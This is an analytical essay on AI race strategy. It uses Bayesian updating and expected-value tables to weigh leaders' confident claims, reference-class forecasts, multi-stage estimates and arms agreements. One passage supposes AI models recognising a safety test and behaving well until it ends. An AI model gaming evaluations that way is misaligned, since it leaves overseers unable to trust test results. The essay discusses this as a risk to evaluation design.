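An outside evaluator's findings can be strong evidence about whether a company controls its AI. The company's own confidence is much weaker evidence, because companies tend to sound sure of themselves whether or not they have control. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, lets us calculate how much weaker. The numbers in the examples that follow are illustrative unless they come with a source.

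Suppose there are 1,000 projects in separate AI races, and 300 of them are capable of a safe win. The leaders of 95% of the capable projects say they will win safely. The leaders of 85% of the other 700 say the same, some because they are overconfident and some because they want to impress investors. The claim therefore comes from 285 capable projects and 595 incapable ones, so about 32% of the 880 leaders who say this are right, compared with the 30% we would estimate without hearing any claims.

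The rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false:

odds after the claim = odds before it × (how often capable leaders make the claim ÷ how often incapable leaders make it)

Here the odds start at 3 to 7, or 0.43, a probability of 30%. Multiplying them by 0.95/0.85 gives odds of 0.48, or a probability of 32%. Bickel (2014), in *Model fusion and multiple testing in the likelihood paradigm*, treats a ratio of this kind as the weight of the evidence, so a claim with a ratio close to 1 has almost no weight.

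An admission of doubt should count for more than a confident claim. Only 15 capable projects and 105 incapable ones have leaders who don't promise a safe win, so hearing no promise lowers the chance that a project is capable from 30% to 12.5%. When a researcher at Anthropic reports that alignment training often fails to carry over to new situations, that should change people's minds more than an assurance from the same company.

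Independent evidence works better than taking 30 points off every confident claim. A flat discount would penalise careful forecasters, such as the Canadian analysts who weren't confident enough, and anyone who knew about it could add 30 points beforehand. If 80% of capable projects would pass a certain safety test and only 20% of incapable ones would, a pass multiplies the odds that a project is capable by four, raising the chance from 32% to 66%. Passing a second, equally good and independent test would raise it to 88%. Having a second team only reread the first team's results would leave it at 66%.

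The test also has to be hard to fool. If AI models can recognise it and behave well until it is over, perhaps 60% of incapable projects would pass. A pass would then raise the chance that a project is capable to only 39%.

### Choosing a starting figure

The obvious source for the 30% in this example is past cases. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky recommended this approach in 1979, but *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021) notes that their only rule for choosing cases was that they should be similar. *Model Combination and Adjustment* calls the result "reference class tennis". For example, one person cites Iraq, another cites the Moon landing, and neither accepts the other's comparison.

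The usual remedy is to combine several reference classes. *Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) found that, for private-equity investments, a whole class of similar cases gave better results than a few cases the investor already knew well. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989), a review of the research, concluded that combining forecasts can make them substantially more accurate, and that simple methods often do about as well as complex ones.

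*combining forecasts* gives a method that works for small sets of cases. The forecaster first corrects each class's success rate for any known bias, then takes a weighted average. The weight of a class is

1 / (*s*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/(*N* − 1)),

where *p* is its success rate, *N* is the number of cases and *s* is how far the class might be off because its cases differ from the new one.

For example, initiators won 55% of the 79 large wars that Lindley and Schildkraut counted, and democracies won 14 of the 15 wars they started in Reiter and Stam's data (93%). Winning a war militarily is easier than winning an AI race safely, so both rates need lowering. The gap Lebow found between military victories and achieved war aims suggests subtracting about 25 points, which leaves 30% and 68%. If each rate could be off by 20 points as a guide to AI, the two get about equal weight, and their weighted average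 is 49%.

Four times as many wars with the same success rates would still give an estimate of 49%, because most of the uncertainty is about how closely a war resembles an AI race. Someone who thought the success rate for the democratic wars could be off by 40 points would get 38%. The two sets also share many wars, so the average counts some of them twice. None of the wars involved a weapon that might resist its owner, which is a reason to go lower. But the starting figure makes little difference to how much a confident claim raises the estimate. A claim that raises 30% to 32% would raise 49% to 52%.

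*Multitudinous outside views* doubts that weights can solve the problem, because people need some theory of how the world works before they can say which cases are similar. To predict how long Kim Jong Un will live, a demographer might look at North Korean men, and a political scientist at dictators. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, goes further and argues that past cases fail as a guide to something truly new. The economist Robin Hanson replies that it is too easy to invent theories about new things, so people should rely on ideas that have already worked elsewhere. *Model Combination and Adjustment* quotes both and recommends combining several reference classes, then adjusting for what one knows about the specific case.

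That last step can matter more than the weights. In the worked example in *combining forecasts*, the formula gave a 34% chance that Will Smith's memoir, *Will*, would stay among Amazon's three best-selling non-fiction books for another week. A colleague noticed that autobiographies often stay near the top for a while and put the chance well above 50%, and the book did stay in the top three.

*Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024) describes another rule, which adjusts a particular forecast once there is a starting figure. It moves the forecast towards the average of its class by an amount that depends on how predictable the outcome is. If the class average is 30%, a company says 90%, and its forecasts deserve a fifth of the weight, the result is 42%. Analysts can estimate that weight for sales from thousands of old forecasts,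 but there are no old forecasts for control of a superintelligence.

### Four parts that must all come true

To win safely, a country or company must be first, gain a decisive lead, keep control and do only acceptable harm. If each part has a 90% chance and the parts are independent, the chance of all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Someone who is 90% sure of each part may still feel about 90% sure of the whole.

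The defence officials Friedman surveyed were right only 57% of the time when they said they were 90% sure. Using 57% for each part lowers the chance of a safe win to about 11%, though this is a poor estimate.

One problem is that the result depends on whether one corrects the whole claim or each of its parts. An official who is 90% sure of each of four parts should be 66% sure of the whole. In the survey, even statements rated at 10% were true about a third of the time, so those rated at 66% were presumably true between a third and just over half of the time. Correcting the whole claim therefore gives a chance at least three times as high as correcting each part.

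The 57% also comes from particular people answering particular questions quickly. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* notes that when volunteers in the Good Judgment Project said 95%, they were right about 85% of the time, which is still overconfident but much less so. An engineer who has tested a system for a year might do better or worse than either group.

Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, warns against multiplying the probabilities of stages at all. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 2%. After Trump had passed four of them, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but the probability on prediction markets was 74%. Silver should have asked how likely Trump was to pass the fifth stage if he had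 already surprised everyone four times.

Yudkowsky adds that people are reluctant to give any stage a very high probability, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by listing more stages. Ten steps at 57% each come to 0.4%. This would work equally well against warnings and promises about AI. But one of Yudkowsky's readers, who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, pointed out that good forecasters do multiply stages. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who used the method to estimate the danger from AI in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), accepts that it can introduce biases, but replies that when an argument has very few steps, it is easy to miss how many things have to go right.

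The four parts of a safe win are hard to dismiss as padding, because anyone claiming a safe win is claiming all four. How they depend on one another matters more. If each part has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is between 60%, if no two ever fail together, and 90%, if they always fail together. If each has a 57% chance, the range is zero to 57%.

Some of the dependence between the parts makes the claim more likely to be true. Suppose a government is equally likely to be competent, with a 90% chance of succeeding at each part, or incompetent, with a 24% chance. Each part still has a 57% chance on average, but the chance of all four succeeding is 33%, because a competent government tends to succeed at everything.

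Haste has the opposite effect. Suppose a company is equally likely to rush or be careful. If it rushes, it has an 84% chance of being first and a 30% chance of keeping control. If it is careful, it has a 30% chance of being first and an 84% chance of keeping control. Each outcome again has a 57% chance on average, but the chance of achieving both is 25%, compared with 32% if they were independent. Someone who gives four separate probabilities should therefore say how likely each part is if the earlier ones have succeeded, and in particular how likely control is if the company had to hurry to come first.

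### Racing, holding back or agreeing

A low chance of a safe win isn't enough reason to decide against racing, because the alternatives may be worse. Suppose a government values a safe win at 100, a working agreement with its rival at 30, the rival's win at 0 and a catastrophe at −1,000. It can race, hold back alone while its rival races, or make an agreement. The example also assumes that the rival would be less careful.

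| Choice | Safe win | Rival's win | Catastrophe | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, on confident estimates | 75% | 23% | 2% | 55 |
| Race, on discounted estimates | 60% | 30% | 10% | −40 |
| Hold back alone | 5% | 80% | 15% | −145 |
| Working agreement | | | | 30 |

A confident government would rather race than make an agreement, but it prefers the agreement once it discounts its confidence. With or without the discount, it would rather race than hold back alone, so the discount is not a reason to stop while a reckless rival continues.

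The discount lowers the score for racing by 95 points, 15 from the smaller chance of winning and 80 from the greater risk of catastrophe. If the government lowered its estimate of its chance of winning to 60% but left the risk at 2%, racing would score 40 and still beat the agreement. Evidence about whether developers can control what they build therefore matters more to this decision than evidence about generals who expected to win quickly, but wars are least informative about control.

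Raising the risk from 2% to 10% is consistent with Friedman's survey, in which statements that officials called a "remote chance" were true 12% of the time. Neither that figure nor the 57% carries over directly to AI, but the full discount isn't necessary. About a quarter of it, giving a 71% chance of winning and a 4% risk of catastrophe, is enough to make racing only as good as the agreement.

The values are as disputable as the probabilities, so the next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the value of the agreement at 30.

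| Assumption changed | Race, confident | Race, discounted | Hold back alone | Best choice after the discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | −40 | −145 | Agreement |
| Catastrophe is worth −200 | 71 | 40 | −25 | Race |
| Catastrophe is worth −3,000 | 15 | −240 | −445 | Agreement |
| Rival's win is worth −200 | 9 | −100 | −305 | Agreement |
| Holding back carries a 4% risk of catastrophe | 55 | −40 | −35 | Agreement |

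Discounting the confident estimates changes the better choice from racing to the agreement only if a catastrophe is between 3 and 22.5 times as bad as a safe win is good. Racing is better below that range even after the discount, and the agreement is better above it even without the discount.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) gives a reason to choose a low multiple. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will eventually die unless medicine improves enormously. Counting only the interests of people who already exist, he finds that even high risks of catastrophe are often worth accepting. People who also care about future generations will choose a much higher multiple. His argument is about how soon to build superintelligence, so it counts more against a long delay than against an agreement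 that lets both sides build it carefully.

Surprisingly, fearing the rival more makes racing look worse compared with an agreement. If a rival's win is worth −200, racing scores only 9 even on the confident estimate, because it still leaves a 23% chance of losing. *Against racing to AGI* makes the same point more generally, arguing that the wish to keep an adversary from dominating is as much a reason to cooperate as to race. This holds only if the agreement works, which the example has so far assumed.

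With a 4% risk of catastrophe instead of 15%, holding back alone narrowly beats discounted racing.

### The same discount for everyone

Advocates of racing often accept whatever a rival says about itself. Roussel and colleagues describe how the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued against a moratorium on superintelligence. It cited Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The money is evidence that Alibaba is serious about AI. But Wu also has investors to impress, and his roadmap is no better evidence that he will succeed than an American executive's would be.

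Discounting such claims also lowers the estimated danger of holding back. If the 15% risk of catastrophe arises only when the rival builds superintelligence, a 50% chance that it never does would halve the risk and raise the score for holding back from −145 to −70. That is still worse than the discounted score for racing. Holding back unilaterally scores better than racing when the rival's chance of success is below 30%.

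Forecasters have sometimes underestimated AI progress, so this is not a reason to expect AI to progress slowly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of how AI would do on certain tests between 2021 and 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, underestimated the progress. By the second year the experts had improved, but the superforecasters' guesses were still too low. Lowering those forecasts to correct for overconfidence would have made them less accurate.

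Confident forecasts of doom should be discounted in the same way as confident promises. Suppose a well-known pessimist says that superintelligence will almost certainly kill everyone. People who find the danger alarming are more likely to spend their careers warning about it, so many such pessimists would probably say this whether or not it was true. If 95% of them would say it if it were true and 85% if it were false, the warning should raise a 10% estimate of that outcome only to 11%. As with promises, the pessimist's reasons and experiments could be much stronger evidence than his confidence.

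A 10% estimate roughly matches what researchers say. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction or a permanent loss of control. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at more than 10%. These figures are also opinions, and the people who gave them have read one another's work.

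If a pessimist's 95% estimate of the risk of extinction is cut to 11%, racing is still worse than the agreement. With a 60% chance of a safe win, racing is worse whenever the risk of catastrophe is above 3%. But the cut matters a great deal to the case for bombing a rival's data centres. Someone who is 95% sure of extinction might accept a serious risk of nuclear war to prevent it, and that would be much harder to justify at 11%.

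Advocates of an agreement can be overconfident too. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no system of inspections, but kept its weapons programme. New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* quotes the 1984 American report that accused the Soviets of repeatedly violating the convention and of breaking the treaty that limited missile defences.

Suppose that an agreement is worth 30 if it holds and −145 if the rival cheats undetected, because the honest side has then held back alone. If *h* is the chance that it holds, the agreement is worth 175*h* − 145. Once the racers' confidence is discounted, the agreement beats racing only if *h* is above 60%. At the 90% a hopeful diplomat might claim, it is worth about 13. If the real chance is 57%, it is worth about −45, slightly less than racing. Discounting the racers' confidence but not the diplomat's therefore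 biases the comparison toward the agreement.

Better monitoring can change this result. If inspectors caught cheating early enough for the honest side to start racing again, a broken agreement might be worth −80 instead of −145. The agreement would then be better than racing at the discounted odds if it had more than a 36% chance of holding. Negotiators may find it easier to arrange earlier detection than to make a rival trustworthy.

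Whether a government cheats depends partly on its own overconfidence. Suppose its rival is keeping the agreement, so it would certainly be first if it raced in secret. If it thinks its risk of catastrophe is 2%, cheating is worth 78, compared with 30 for keeping its word. If it thinks the risk is 10%, cheating is worth −10. The two options are worth the same at a risk of about 6%. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* makes a similar calculation in which a mutual pause is worth 0. There, if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, cheating is worse than pausing once the risk is above 10%. How bad it would be to lose makes no difference, because a rival that has paused can't win.

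Cheating looks less attractive if the rival can respond before the cheat has won. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which examines agreements that devices in AI chips would help to enforce, gives an example with a 10% risk of catastrophe and a modest prize for winning. In that example, a country would need 3-to-1 odds of winning to make cheating worthwhile. Those odds equal a 75% chance, the same chance of a safe win that the confident government gave itself. The result is sensitive to the size of the prize.
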